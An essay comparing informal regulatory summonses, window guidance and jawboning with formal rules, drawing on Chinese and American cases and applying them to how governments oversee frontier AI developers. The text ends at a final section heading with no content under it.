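# Informal regulatory summonses and the steering of frontier AI developers

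## What a regulatory summons is and how it differs from a rule

A regulatory summons is an official call for a company's managers to attend a meeting, explain themselves and hear demands, without a formal penalty. Many governments use some version of it, and in China it is routine. On 13 May 2025, for example, five Chinese authorities called in the food delivery platforms JD.com, Meituan and Ele.me over problems with how they competed. According to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation and other departments held talks*, the hosts were the commerce and labour ministries, two Communist Party bodies (one for social work and one for internet policy), and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which regulates competition and consumer protection.

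An informal regulatory summons creates no rule and imposes no fine, but companies often change something afterwards or announce that they will. It is much less clear how real the change is, how long it lasts, and whether a published rule would have done more. These questions now matter for artificial intelligence too, because governments have begun to summon the companies that build the most capable models.

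### Yuetan, window guidance and jawboning

The Chinese form of the summons is the *yuetan* (约谈), which translators render as "administrative talk", "interview" or "chat". A regulator picks particular firms, meets their managers in person and tells them what to correct. The Chinese authorities call these corrections "rectification".

Window guidance is a less public practice in which officials give firms unpublished instructions that lack the force of law. The term comes from central banking. Officials at the Bank of Japan used to tell commercial banks how fast to expand their lending, and the People's Bank of China later took up the practice. An official can give such guidance by telephone or in a closed meeting. Outsiders usually hear of it through press leaks, if at all, so a researcher may struggle to establish whether an instruction existed, let alone whether anyone followed it.

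Jawboning is the Western term, American in origin, for officials pressing private firms by persuasion or threat instead of legal order. In the 1960s, American presidents jawboned steelmakers over prices. More recent arguments are mostly about officials pressing social media platforms to take down posts. The word describes a kind of pressure more than a procedure, and it can cover a speech, a letter or a phone call.

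A formal rule, by contrast, is a published, binding requirement with a stated penalty and a route to review in court.

| Instrument | Publicity | Legal basis | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuetan | Regulators often announce the talk, though not always the detailed demands | Statutes and agency rules authorise the meeting | Managers of particular firms |
| Window guidance | Unpublished | No binding instruction; officials lean on their general powers over the firm | One firm or a whole industry |
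| Jawboning | Public or private | Usually none, and constitutions may limit it | Any firm an official wants to move |
| Formal rule | Published | Legislation, or powers that legislation grants | Everyone in the class the rule describes |

The three instruments overlap in practice. Officials can use a yuetan to deliver window guidance, and a Western minister who calls executives to a meeting and then briefs reporters is holding something very close to a yuetan, without the paperwork. All three rely on a credible threat, meaning a sanction that the firm believes will follow if it refuses. Officials who can withdraw a licence or open an investigation may never need to mention the threat.

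### How a yuetan runs

The clearest account of the procedure is a set of provisions that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, wrote for online news services. According to China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services*, an entry in a database of Chinese law, the provisions have ten articles, were issued on 28 April 2015, took effect on 1 June that year and are still valid.

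The CAC was already holding such talks by then. *Errant portals will face warning* (Su, 2015), published in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that it had summoned leaders of Netease and Sina, two of the largest web portals, in February and April. The CAC said that trial talks had led firms to correct illegal practices, according to MLex's *China’s Internet regulator publishes rules on handling online news service providers* (2015). The regulator was assessing its own trial, and this is an early example of a claim that recurs throughout the Chinese record.

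Article 2 defines a summons as the step the CAC or a local office takes when a news service has seriously broken the law or the rules. The regulator calls in the people responsible, holds a warning talk, points out the problems and orders them to improve. Kenji Yamamoto, a journalism professor at Nihon University, translates the definition into Japanese in *中国におけるオンラインニュース管理規定* (山本, 2016), a guide to China's online news rules.

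On paper, a serious violation triggers a summons. Su counts nine problem areas in the provisions, while Chinascope's *China Tightens Internet Censorship by Interviewing Internet Companies* counts ten. They include slow handling of complaints from the public, slow handling of illegal content, and making illegitimate money by publishing or deleting news. Several depend on an official's judgement of what counts as slow or serious, so the regulator has considerable discretion over whom to summon.

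Officials must tell the firm the reason for the meeting in advance and agree a time, a place and a list of participants. They call in the head of the company or its editor-in-chief, according to Chinascope. At least two law enforcement officers attend and keep a record. Article 9, again in 山本's translation, obliges the firm to cooperate and forbids it to refuse or obstruct the talk. A formal rule therefore requires managers to attend a yuetan, but the demands they hear there may not appear in any rule.

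Once officials have made their demands, the provisions require the firm to rectify the problems promptly, and the officials set any specific deadline. In November 2018, for instance, the CAC met ten companies that run social media or self-publishing platforms, including Baidu, Sina and Netease, and demanded an immediate cleanup of "problematic accounts". Teng (2018) reports in *Social Media Execs Get Stern Talk on Self Media Chaos* that the activities ranged from fabricating rumours to publishing "vulgar" content. "Vulgar" is a vague standard, so a company that wants to be safe will probably delete more than the regulator intended.

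Rectification can also be expensive in itself. When the CAC told several apps, including the live-streaming platform Huajiao, to rectify vulgar content in December 2023, the apps had to stop registering new users in the meantime, according to Bloomberg's *China Regulator Orders Several Apps to ‘Rectify’ Vulgar Content* (2023). For a business that depends on growth, such a freeze may hurt more than a modest fine.

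Regulators often publicise the talk afterwards. The CAC announced the 2018 meeting two days after it took place. Publication alerts the firm's users and investors, and shows other companies what the regulator currently dislikes. It also gives the regulator something to show its superiors, whether or not the accounts are removed.

The last step is follow-up. The record of the talk goes into the file for the firm's annual inspection. If the firm doesn't correct the problem, officials can move to warnings, fines, closure or the loss of its licence. Escalation means moving from a talk to an investigation, a fine, a suspension or a new law, and the CAC described it openly from the start. Fan Li, the official who presented the provisions in 2015, told reporters that portals that had not fixed their problems after several summonses would face heavier punishment. The word "several" suggests that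 a firm could expect more than one talk before anything worse happened.

### What the law adds, and what it leaves out

A regulatory interview is not a penalty under Chinese law. When the CAC issued general enforcement procedures in 2017, Ron Cai, a lawyer at the American firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explained in *China's Cybersecurity Regulators Issue Procedural Rules to Strengthen Enforcement Power* (2017) that the interview fits none of the types of penalty in the Administrative Penalty Law and that the CAC added it as a step before a penalty. Cai also notes that the 2015 provisions do not specify what rights a firm has if it objects to the interview or to the demands.

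A later draft of the same procedures, available in English as DigiChina's *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments* (2022), shows how large that gap is. Under the draft, officials who intend to punish a firm must first tell it the facts, the reasons and the legal basis. The firm has three working days to answer, and officials may not increase the punishment because it argued back. Before a large fine, the loss of a licence or an order to stop business, the firm can demand a hearing, which is normally public. The written decision must give the evidence and explain how to appeal, and the firm can then sue.

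The article on talks is one sentence long. Before deciding on a punishment, officials may interview the firm, and they must make a transcript.

A company that thinks a demand is wrong therefore has little to appeal against, since nobody has issued a decision. It can comply, or it can refuse and wait for a penalty that it could challenge, by which time it has defied its regulator. The draft also supplies a reason to give way early: officials may not punish a minor violation that the firm promptly corrected and that did no harm. (The CAC adopted the final version in February 2023, and it took effect that June, according to Digital Policy Alert.)

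The talks have widened in scope since the 2015 provisions, which covered only news services. The 2017 procedures extended to internet content in general, and three national statutes now authorise talks as well: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Under these statutes, officials can call a company in over a significant security or data risk without first establishing a violation. This matters for AI because much of what worries governments is harm that has not happened yet.

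Chinese observers disagreed about the practice from the beginning. Chen Xinxin, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that the talks let firms learn why a rule exists and tell officials about their difficulties in applying it. Chen added that regulators of tourism, the environment and public security already used the same system. The Beijing lawyer Li Heping called the legal basis doubtful in Radio Free Asia's *China's New Internet Rules Raise Questions Over Role of Agency*, and compared the talks to the invitations to "drink tea" that Chinese police use to warn and intimidate rights lawyers.

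The two descriptions are compatible, because a conversation that managers are reluctant to refuse is still a good way to exchange information. But the benefit Chen describes depends on managers speaking frankly to people who can close their business, and the provisions give managers no particular protection for doing so.

### Counting talks

In 2025 local branches of the CAC summoned 5,811 websites and platforms (about 16 a day), issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). Xinhua's *China builds cyber legal framework with over 180 laws, regulations* (2026) gives the same totals from a CAC report of 28 April 2026, and adds that the authorities shut down 9,637 websites and apps. The pattern looks similar in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, where regulators held 259 talks and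 penalised 15 companies in 2025, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases*.

So there were roughly eleven talks for every fine nationally, and 17 for every penalised company in Changsha. These ratios are not success rates, and the national one does not show that ten firms in eleven complied after a talk. The figures do not link talks to fines, and an operator that paid a fine may never have had a talk. There were also about 3,800 more closures than summonses, so unless the two counts use very different units, officials must have shut many sites without summoning anyone. A low number of fines is to be expected if firms complied, but equally if officials rarely checked.

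The totals also rise and fall with the regulator's effort. A year with a big campaign against rumours will produce more talks even if the platforms behave as before. Measuring the effect of talks would require following the same firms before and after a talk and comparing them with similar firms that no regulator summoned.

### Four things that can follow a summons

Much of the confusion about whether summonses "work" comes from running together four different outcomes.

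Attendance is the least informative, because it is close to automatic where the law forbids refusal, and elsewhere few executives want to snub a minister. A promise by the firm, whether public or private, is a little more informative. Some promises are much easier to check than others, and a pledge to "strengthen internal review" can hardly be checked at all.

Changed conduct means that the firm does what was asked and keeps doing it after attention has moved elsewhere. In nominal compliance, the firm makes promises or visible gestures but leaves the targeted conduct as it was. Reduced harm is the purpose of a summons, but it may not follow even when the firm changes its conduct. If a platform removes its rumour-mongers and they move to a rival's site, the platform has complied fully but the public is no better off. This movement of discouraged activity to another firm, product or place is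 called displacement.

Each later stage of a summons leaves less public evidence. In September 2025 the market regulator in the city of Zhengzhou held a talk with Ctrip, the online travel company, and found that it had placed unreasonable restrictions on merchants' transactions and pricing. The regulator issued a formal rectification order on 4 September. Separately, regulators in Guizhou province told five platforms to inspect and correct themselves. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, notes that the details of what those five did are not public, and that the national regulator, SAMR, opened its own investigation in January 2026. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the authorities made demands, but cannot directly see whether merchants got better terms. The national investigation suggests that the local measures had not settled the matter, though SAMR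 may have had other reasons for opening it.

ProMarket also mentions a tiered system in which provincial authorities and SAMR coordinate their steps, starting with a reminder. This resembles the enforcement pyramid of regulatory theory, in which officials begin with persuasion and move towards punishment only when persuasion fails.

### Frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known Western examples, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the leading Chinese developers. There are so few of these companies that a minister could easily summon all their chief executives to a single meeting.

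A government might ask a developer to delay a model, let officials test it before release, or keep certain customers from using its most dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in other people's software. It might also want the company to protect the model better against theft, report serious incidents promptly, or tell the police when a user appears to be planning violence. Canada's government has already called OpenAI to Ottawa over this last question.

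Outsiders can follow some of these demands further through the four outcomes than others. Everyone can see a delayed release. When a company promises to alert the police about dangerous users, outsiders can see the meeting and read the promise, but the conduct is harder to check. The company's staff and software decide which private conversations to report, and only the company knows how many it did not report. The harm is even harder to measure, because such attacks are so rare that a year without one would prove very little.

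## The case for informal pressure

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University who advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2011 and 2012, argued in *Agency Threats* (2011) that an official threat can be better than a rule when an industry is changing quickly and nobody is sure of the facts. Most legal scholars instead treat such threats as an abuse of power or a symptom of broken rulemaking.

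Wu's definition of a threat includes private meetings with firms, warning letters and official speeches, so a regulatory summons would normally qualify. The official must give some warning of action over something the firm is doing or plans to do. A study or guideline that only expresses an opinion does not count.

### Wu's argument

Wu thinks an agency that is worried about a new industry and has ruled out threats is left with two bad choices, making law or leaving the industry alone. *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014), a hostile reply that quotes Wu's essay at length, gives Wu's objection to making law. The agency would be making "law likely to last a long time based on poorly developed facts", and court challenges would then leave everyone unsure whether the law stood. Wu draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is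 scattered among too many people for a central planner to gather. Officials who write detailed rules for an industry they can't predict are guessing, and a wrong guess may bind firms for years.

Regulators who wait may be too late to change an industry's business models, which harden in its early years. In a passage that Technology Liberation Front's *Twitter, the Monopolist?* (2011) reproduces in order to attack it, Wu warns that the public's interest "may be entirely unrepresented during the industry's formative period", and that the industry may be "baked" by the time anyone exercises real oversight.

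A threat is Wu's way out. Officials tell firms what worries them, the firms adjust, and if the worry turns out to be mistaken the officials drop it. Wu calls "speed and flexibility" the greatest advantage of the approach, and adds that firms themselves may prefer it to the paralysis of formal proceedings. (Wu knew how this sounds. The essay closes with a joke about Don Corleone, who also got by without public consultations.)

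The main example is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the freedom to use any application. No rule required them to do so. The next year the FCC opened an investigation into Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. In less than a month the company signed a settlement, promised to behave as Powell had asked and paid $15,000. The FCC did not adopt binding rules on the subject until 2010. If it had waited for them before acting, telephone companies could have blocked a rival service for six years.

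Powell's speech may deserve less of the credit than this suggests, because Madison River gave way to an investigation, which is already an escalation. It was also a small company. When the FCC later tried to enforce similar principles against the much larger Comcast, Comcast went to court, and in 2010 the judges ruled that the FCC had no authority to enforce them. A threat with weak legal backing may therefore work mainly on firms that can't afford to test it.

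Wu's other example is more about cost than speed. In January 2010 the FTC wrote to 78 retailers that it was concerned that clothes they sold as bamboo were really rayon. It had taken formal action against four manufacturers the summer before, but it doesn't seem to have known whether any particular retailer was selling mislabelled clothes. Wu considers a letter useful in that situation because it can stop the conduct before the agency has established the facts. One form letter is also far cheaper than 78 investigations. Part of the saving comes from shifting costs to retailers, though, since even one whose labels were accurate now has to check them or take the clothes off the shelf.

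Wu supports informal threats only when the industry is new or changing fast, or when little is known about the practice, and considers them "much harder to justify" in a settled industry. Wu would also presume some uses abusive, such as a threat that gets around a limit Congress has set. The approach "relies on faith that agencies will be good proxies for the public's interest", a faith that Brito does not share.

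The first condition implies that the case for informal pressure is temporary, since industries settle. *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) makes this explicit by comparing two American agencies. The FCC first used threats to regulate the internet but soon turned them into binding rules, while the Food and Drug Administration relied on threats to regulate software for a long time. Cortez thinks that agencies need not be so timid about regulating new technology, but that if they do use threats, they should soon follow them with binding action.

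### The Chinese defence of the yuetan

Chinese scholars defend talks in much older fields than those where Wu would defend them, including pollution and tax. In *环保约谈*, a study of environmental talks, Zhang Feng (2018) reasons that pollution is technical and affects everyone, and that a fine comes only after the river is dirty. Zhang argues that a talk lets officials warn early and work out a remedy with the people responsible, whereas ordinary enforcement sets the two sides against each other.

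Most of the talks Zhang discusses are a poor guide to how companies would respond. The environment ministry, under measures it issued in 2014, calls in the leaders of local governments that have neglected their environmental duties. A mayor whose career depends on superiors in the same hierarchy has reasons to comply that a company's chief executive doesn't have.

*On Tax Interview Mechanism*, a Chinese law article, presents tax talks as a non-coercive way to prevent disputes. The tax office tells a taxpayer that something looks wrong, and the taxpayer can fix it before anyone has to prove an offence. This works best on people who made a mistake or misread the law. It does much less about deliberate fraud, and the article criticizes the system for having no penalty for fraudulent taxpayers.

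Talks are also less work for officials, who can skip most of the procedure that a fine requires. An agency with a fixed staff can therefore hold many more talks than it can impose fines, and it can hold them before any violation occurs if data or security is at risk.

This may help explain why talks have become a main tool for regulating online content, as Li Wenjuan and Wang Guohua (2024) report in *回应性监管视角下互联网行政约谈的实践检视与制度反思*, a study of 265 documents about internet talks. But the popularity of talks with officials is weak evidence that they work, since officials would also favour a tool that merely saved them trouble.

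These Chinese scholars value yuetan but want it to be more formal, and none of them would leave it to the official's discretion alone. Zhang asks for procedures fixed in law and wider participation. The tax article recommends a proper statutory basis and better protection of taxpayers. Li and Wang want real two-way communication, and penalties that rise in steps from the first talk.

### Frontier models

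Frontier AI fits Wu's description better than bamboo shirts do, because the technology is new, developers replace their models within months, and officials know much less about the models than the companies do. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* that less than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that the center needs $84 million a year.

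Wu's view implies that an office in this position shouldn't write detailed technical rules. It could instead call the developer in and ask how the model works and what the company has tested before demanding anything. But an official who knows too little to write a good rule may also know too little to notice what the developer has left out. Brito similarly objects to Wu that officials guess just as badly when they threaten as when they legislate. Wu would have to answer that a bad threat is easier to take back than a bad law. That is plausible for a request to delay a model, which officials can withdraw with one telephone call, though the developer will have lost sales in the meantime.

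American officials and developers defended voluntary testing on similar grounds in 2026, after models appeared that could quickly find flaws in software. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the Commerce Department announced agreements in May to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block them. This would give the government what it most lacks, knowledge, without making it decide which models are safe enough to sell.

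Sources at the leading companies told Axios that the companies were cooperating to get defensive tools quickly to the people who protect computer systems, and to avoid "more draconian steps" by the government. The second reason describes what was effectively a credible threat, which is hard to reconcile with the administration's defence that the testing provisions in the president's June executive order were voluntary. By July the government had used export controls against one developer, Anthropic, so other companies had good reason to keep officials happy whatever the order said.

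That month OpenAI announced the wide release of its model GPT-5.6 after talks with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive" and said that both sides would learn from the first attempt how to do it better. Altman was making Wu's argument about flexibility, but his company had just got what it wanted, and a developer still waiting for informal approval might have described the process differently. Asad Ramzanali, who worked on technology policy under President Biden, had less reason to praise the administration. He called its efforts "the right thing for the companies and for the government", given the circumstances, but blamed the situation on years in which the United States had passed no technology laws to build on.

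### A talk this week, a statute in two years

Suppose that on Monday outside testers find a way to trick a new model into writing working attacks on hospital software. On Wednesday officials call in the developer's managers. By Friday the company has agreed to block the trick and to offer the model's strongest hacking abilities only to customers it has vetted. If the block also stops honest security researchers from doing their work, officials can ask for a narrower one the next week.

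Legislators start on the same Monday and take two years. That is optimistic for the United States, where Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety law despite years of attempts by both parties. Models change much faster. The OpenAI model that worried Washington in early May 2026 was GPT-5.5, and by July the company was releasing GPT-5.6. A developer that releases a new model every three months will have released eight more by the time the statute takes effect, and one that releases every six months will have released four. Some would be minor updates, but a statute that prescribed the fix for the original model, such as a particular kind of filter, could easily oblige developers to maintain something useless.

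A statute need not be so specific, though. A law requiring developers to test every model for such abilities before release would apply to every developer in the country, and to later models as well as the first. Friday's agreement covers one company and, unless officials asked for more, one model. The example therefore supports Wu most strongly where the right technical fix is likely to change, and much less where the government wants something general, such as testing or incident reports.

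A government can talk to the developer now while it drafts a law for later. But Álvarez Ugarte (2026) notes in *Ruling by bullying*, a review of how governments use threats of regulation, that officials may feel a rule is no longer necessary once firms comply. Dropping the rule saves everyone trouble if the firms keep complying, but if they stop, the government has lost two years and has to begin again.

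### What the view depends on

Informal pressure is the better choice only if firms comply, the change lasts as long as the danger does, and the demands are sound.

Considerable evidence shows that pressure changes how firms behave. Álvarez Ugarte lists studies from many industries, including one on Swedish textile companies that committed to using less of certain chemicals. Research on hedge funds suggests that pressure on an industry may sometimes achieve more than regulation. The legal scholar Guy Halfteck, whom Álvarez Ugarte cites, adds that threats make it easier for the two sides to bargain, and so may lead to better measures. But a firm that volunteers in order to avoid a rule has a strong incentive to offer the least that will satisfy the official. The evidence probably also overstates how well threats work, because researchers can find little trace of a threat that was made in a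 private meeting and quietly ignored.

Evidence that the changes last is harder to find. Liu Ruoxuan and Fan Bo (2023), in *行政检查、行政约谈能提升平台规制的效果吗？*, tracked what people wrote about Chinese ride-hailing platforms on the social network Weibo before and after government action. Sentiment improved after both talks and inspections, but neither effect lasted, and the effect of inspections was more robust. Weibo posts reflect how the public felt, which may differ from how safe the rides were. A supporter of Wu's position could also reply that in frontier AI a promise only has to hold until the next model, when officials can hold another talk. But officials would then have to hold a talk for every release by every developer, which would remove much of the saving in time and staff.

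Whether the demands are sound depends on who makes them. In the 1970s Richard Wiley, then chair of the FCC, pressed broadcasters to keep early-evening programs suitable for children. He later testified that this was only a suggestion: "Here are some thoughts I have." The broadcasters swiftly complied. In 2025 ABC took the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's show off the air after a later FCC chair publicly pressed it to do so. Powell had used the same kind of pressure to protect internet calls. None of the three chairs first had to propose a rule and answer objections to it.

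## The case for formal rules

Before an American agency adopts a binding rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, and explain its decision well enough to withstand a court challenge. Critics of informal pressure think these steps are worth the delay. Their objections vary in strength, and several also apply to badly made rules.

### Getting around courts and the public

Brito argues that agencies have more options than the two Wu offers, a premature rule or no oversight. An agency that lacks facts can open a public inquiry, hold workshops, or start a rulemaking and drop it if the worry proves mistaken. American law also allows emergency rules. The FCC didn't ask the public whether it could enforce Powell's four freedoms until 2007, three years after the speech, and Brito points out that it could have asked first.

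An inquiry doesn't stop anything while it runs, though, so Madison River's customers might have gone without internet calls until it ended. An emergency rule would be quicker, but only an agency with power over the subject can issue one, and there may be no such agency for AI models. President Trump took control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

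In *Against Jawboning* (2015), the law professor Derek Bambauer examined how American officials press internet companies with threats "at the edge of or outside their authority". He found the practice troubling under both constitutional principle and theories of good process. Bambauer argued that the legitimacy of informal pressure should depend on how tightly the constitution limits what the government could do openly. By that standard, a request to change what a chatbot says about politics would be much more suspect than a request to guard a model against theft.

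*Jawboning and lawboning*, an essay by the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen for CELE, an Argentine research centre on free expression, retells one of Bambauer's examples. Jim Hood, then attorney general of Mississippi, threatened to prosecute Google over matters such as pharmaceutical regulations, as part of a scheme by Sony and other entertainment companies to make Google remove copyrighted material. Google sued, and a lower court barred Hood from enforcing a subpoena or bringing a case over content that other people had posted. An appeals court later lifted the ban, according to Justia's *Google, Inc. v. Hood* (2016). The judges saw no imminent harm, because the subpoena had no force until a court backed it and Hood might never bring a case.

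Google therefore had little to challenge until it was penalized, much like a Chinese firm after a yuetan. Brito describes a similar problem with the Food and Drug Administration's warning letters. The agency has sometimes advised government purchasers not to deal with a drug company until the company resolves the complaint in the letter. When companies sued, the agency argued that the dispute was not ready for a court.

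Informal pressure can also revive a proposal that has failed in public. Congress dropped SOPA and PIPA, two bills against online piracy, but major internet companies later adopted some of the same measures voluntarily. Álvarez Ugarte cites a description of these arrangements as "secret handshake deals". The bills' opponents had won the public debate, but nobody invited them to the discussions that led to these deals.

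Wu answers that a company can always refuse, and the agency must then take formal action, which the company can contest. Brito tests this claim against the case of Buckyballs, small magnetic balls that Maxfield & Oberton sold to adults as a desk toy. Some children swallowed such magnets and needed surgery. The firm added warnings and dropped about 600 retailers that didn't meet its new conditions for keeping the product away from children. In July 2012 the Consumer Product Safety Commission nevertheless told it and other sellers to stop selling the magnets and recall them. Eleven companies agreed and two, including Maxfield & Oberton, refused.

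The commission's staff then contacted the firm's retailers, and Amazon and several others stopped selling Buckyballs. The commission brought a formal complaint, so the firm got the process that Wu promised. But the firm had gone out of business by December, before anyone ruled on the complaint.

Brito relies heavily on the founder's account, and the injuries were serious, though few (the complaint listed 22, about one for every 100,000 sets sold). Still, the case exposes a weakness in Wu's answer. A company can refuse a demand that officials make of it, but it can't refuse on behalf of its retailers. An AI developer that rents its computers from a cloud provider could be in the same position.

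The formal process also had problems. The commission adopted a rule against such magnets in 2014, a court struck it down in 2016 because the commission had not adequately explained its findings, and a replacement did not come until 2022. Magnet sellers may see this history as proof that judges protect them from careless regulators, but parents may view it less favorably.

Judges can also misuse their power. Bambauer thinks courts have the best tools against jawboning, since they can order a platform to restore one post or make an agency that keeps jawboning report its contacts with companies. But in *Be Careful What You Ask For* (Knight Institute, 2023), Bambauer worries that partisan plaintiffs pick friendly judges. The first judge in a case about government pressure on social media forbade officials to communicate with organisations that weren't part of the lawsuit.

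### Enemies and friends

When officials publish no criteria for a decision, outsiders can't check whether they treated critics and friends alike. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

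The article offers no evidence that either thing has happened. It concedes that the government's action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that the secrecy makes a sound decision look the same as a corrupt one. The think tank wants Congress to write a framework that lets the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

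Officials can also use formal powers to act on a grudge. The government blocked Anthropic's models with export controls, a legal instrument, and at the end of June 2026 it had still not explained why one of them remained blocked. Industries also capture rules. Brito quotes economists who have concluded that regulation often serves private interests, but their evidence comes largely from ordinary, formal regulation, so it also counts against the method Brito prefers. Brito replies that public comment and review at least limit what officials can do.

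That modest claim is probably correct. Entertainment companies that lobby for a copyright statute have to win votes on a published text, whereas Sony and its allies needed the support of only one attorney general. A formal measure also gives its target something to challenge. The Trump administration, for example, has had to defend in federal court its attempt to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

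### Planning ahead

Wu borrowed Hayek's point that planners know too little, and Brito replies with another of Hayek's arguments. Hayek wrote that under the rule of law, government is bound by "rules fixed and announced beforehand", so people can foresee how it will use its power and plan accordingly. A company can't plan this way if it depends on what an official happens to want next month.

Brito also doubts that threats are as easy to withdraw as Wu supposes, because a regulator who backs down may lose the reputation that made the threat work. And if mistakes have smaller consequences, officials may make more of them.

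In June 2026 the software industry made much the same complaint about the vetting of AI models. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026), relaying reporting by Politico, quotes Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, on the "real need for a formal process". Industry representatives were also wary of asking the White House what its policy was, in case it responded with export controls. This weakens one of the main arguments for talks, that they let the two sides exchange information, because companies that are afraid to ask questions are unlikely to volunteer much.

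Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and complained of an almost complete moratorium on new releases. But officials cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for wide release less than two weeks later. Wu counts this kind of quick reversal in favour of informality.

A published law may be no clearer than an informal request. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to manage "systemic risks", and Leerssen argues that officials could use that phrase to justify almost any demand about content. Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, used the provision to press platforms publicly on subjects from Ukraine to Donald Trump, a practice Leerssen calls "lawboning". The limits of Breton's authority are so unclear that it is hard to say whether he exceeded them, and the EU's highest court may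 take years to settle them.

The predictability argument therefore supports precise rules, but a rule that prescribes a technical fix soon becomes outdated, like the filter in the hospital example. A rule could instead set out a precise procedure, which would fit Lekas's request for a formal process. It could state who reviews a new model, how many days they have, what reasons they must give and where the developer can appeal.

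### Why Chinese regulation swings

Angela Huyue Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, describes how abruptly policy towards a whole industry can change when officials face few legal constraints. The Chinese authorities were lenient towards online platforms for years, then began a crackdown in late 2020. Within about a year, the market regulator, SAMR, had fined Alibaba and Meituan a total of $3.3 billion. Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, attributes the change to how information and orders travel through the Chinese state.

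China's top leaders hold great power but are generalists, so they leave most decisions to specialised regulators. Those regulators depend on their superiors for their careers, and when the leaders want the technology industry to grow, a regulator who cracks down on it risks obstructing national policy. Officials have also become more afraid of making mistakes since an anti-corruption campaign began in 2012. Regulators therefore do little and report little bad news to their superiors. Companies lobby for leniency and look for gaps between agencies. The payments company Ant, for example, presented itself as a technology firm to avoid the rules for financial institutions. Merchants, drivers and customers have few ways to complain, because the state censors the media and suppresses protest.

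Problems build up until a crisis forces the leaders to notice them. They then mobilise the whole bureaucracy, and the incentives reverse. Agencies competing for jurisdiction can now gain power by being strict, and each pursues its own narrow goals with little thought for the wider damage. Courts rarely restrain them, and few companies sue, though in theory they could. Alibaba, for example, thanked the regulators after they fined it almost $2.8 billion.

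Zhang (2021), in a draft of the same article, compared the pattern to "bang-bang control", an engineering term for a controller that switches abruptly between two states. A simple heater works this way, and if its thermometer is slow, the room gets too cold and then too hot. Zhang's remedy would presumably include having officials report problems earlier, which would give the leaders less reason to overreact.

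The theory persuasively explains why the swings are so wide, but it doesn't predict when the next one will come. It also only partly supports the case for formal rules, because much of the crackdown was formal. SAMR issued guidelines and imposed fines, and the internet regulator, the CAC, wrote strict new data rules. Written rules did not steady Chinese policy, because the same hierarchy decided when to enforce them and few judges restrained it.

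In the United States, by contrast, a federal judge threw out two antitrust cases against Facebook in June 2021 despite strong public pressure to regulate the company. Zhang considers such judicial review an important brake on sudden swings. But it also slows justified action, and Zhang credits the Chinese system with mobilising quickly and restoring some of the balance between innovation and regulation.

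### Rivals and users

Private talks can put companies that weren't invited at a disadvantage. In August 2026 the White House told a handful of technology firms that it would not publish its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), people in the industry worried that other firms might stay out because they knew too little about it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Thierer has long criticized the regulation of fast-moving industries, but the Center for American Progress, which wants much more AI regulation, uses almost the same phrase.

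However, unequal treatment is sometimes right. If only one company has a model that can break into hospital computers, officials have a good reason to call in only that company. If several companies have such a model, officials can invite them all, as the Chinese authorities did with the three food delivery platforms in 2025. Uniform rules also disadvantage small developers, who pay proportionately more for the same paperwork.

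Users are usually worse off than rivals, since they may never learn that officials were involved. In the Knight Institute's *Six Things About Jawboning* (2023), Daphne Keller describes a government unit that referred posts to platforms for removal. The people who wrote the posts were not told of the state's role, and the unit kept no record of what was removed. Keller adds that officials can violate users' rights without coercing the platform. The person who wrote a post might therefore have a complaint even if the platform was happy to delete it.

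Álvarez Ugarte shows how little of this is visible from outside. In a case about the Biden administration and social media, a court described 92 events from 2021, and 67 of them were emails, calls or meetings. Critics have disputed the court's account, and the share may be unusually high because a lawsuit naturally concentrates on private messages. Even so, the public could not have followed most of these exchanges as they happened.

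Users of AI models could lose out in the same way. If a company privately agrees to restrict a model's hacking abilities, security researchers who depend on those abilities have no hearing at which to object. They could comment on a proposed rule, though well-funded companies would probably comment at greater length. Álvarez Ugarte suggests allowing informal talks but requiring officials and companies to keep records of their contacts and disclose them regularly. If those contacts concerned a security flaw, some details would have to wait until the developer had fixed it, because publishing them sooner would help attackers.

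### When attention moves on

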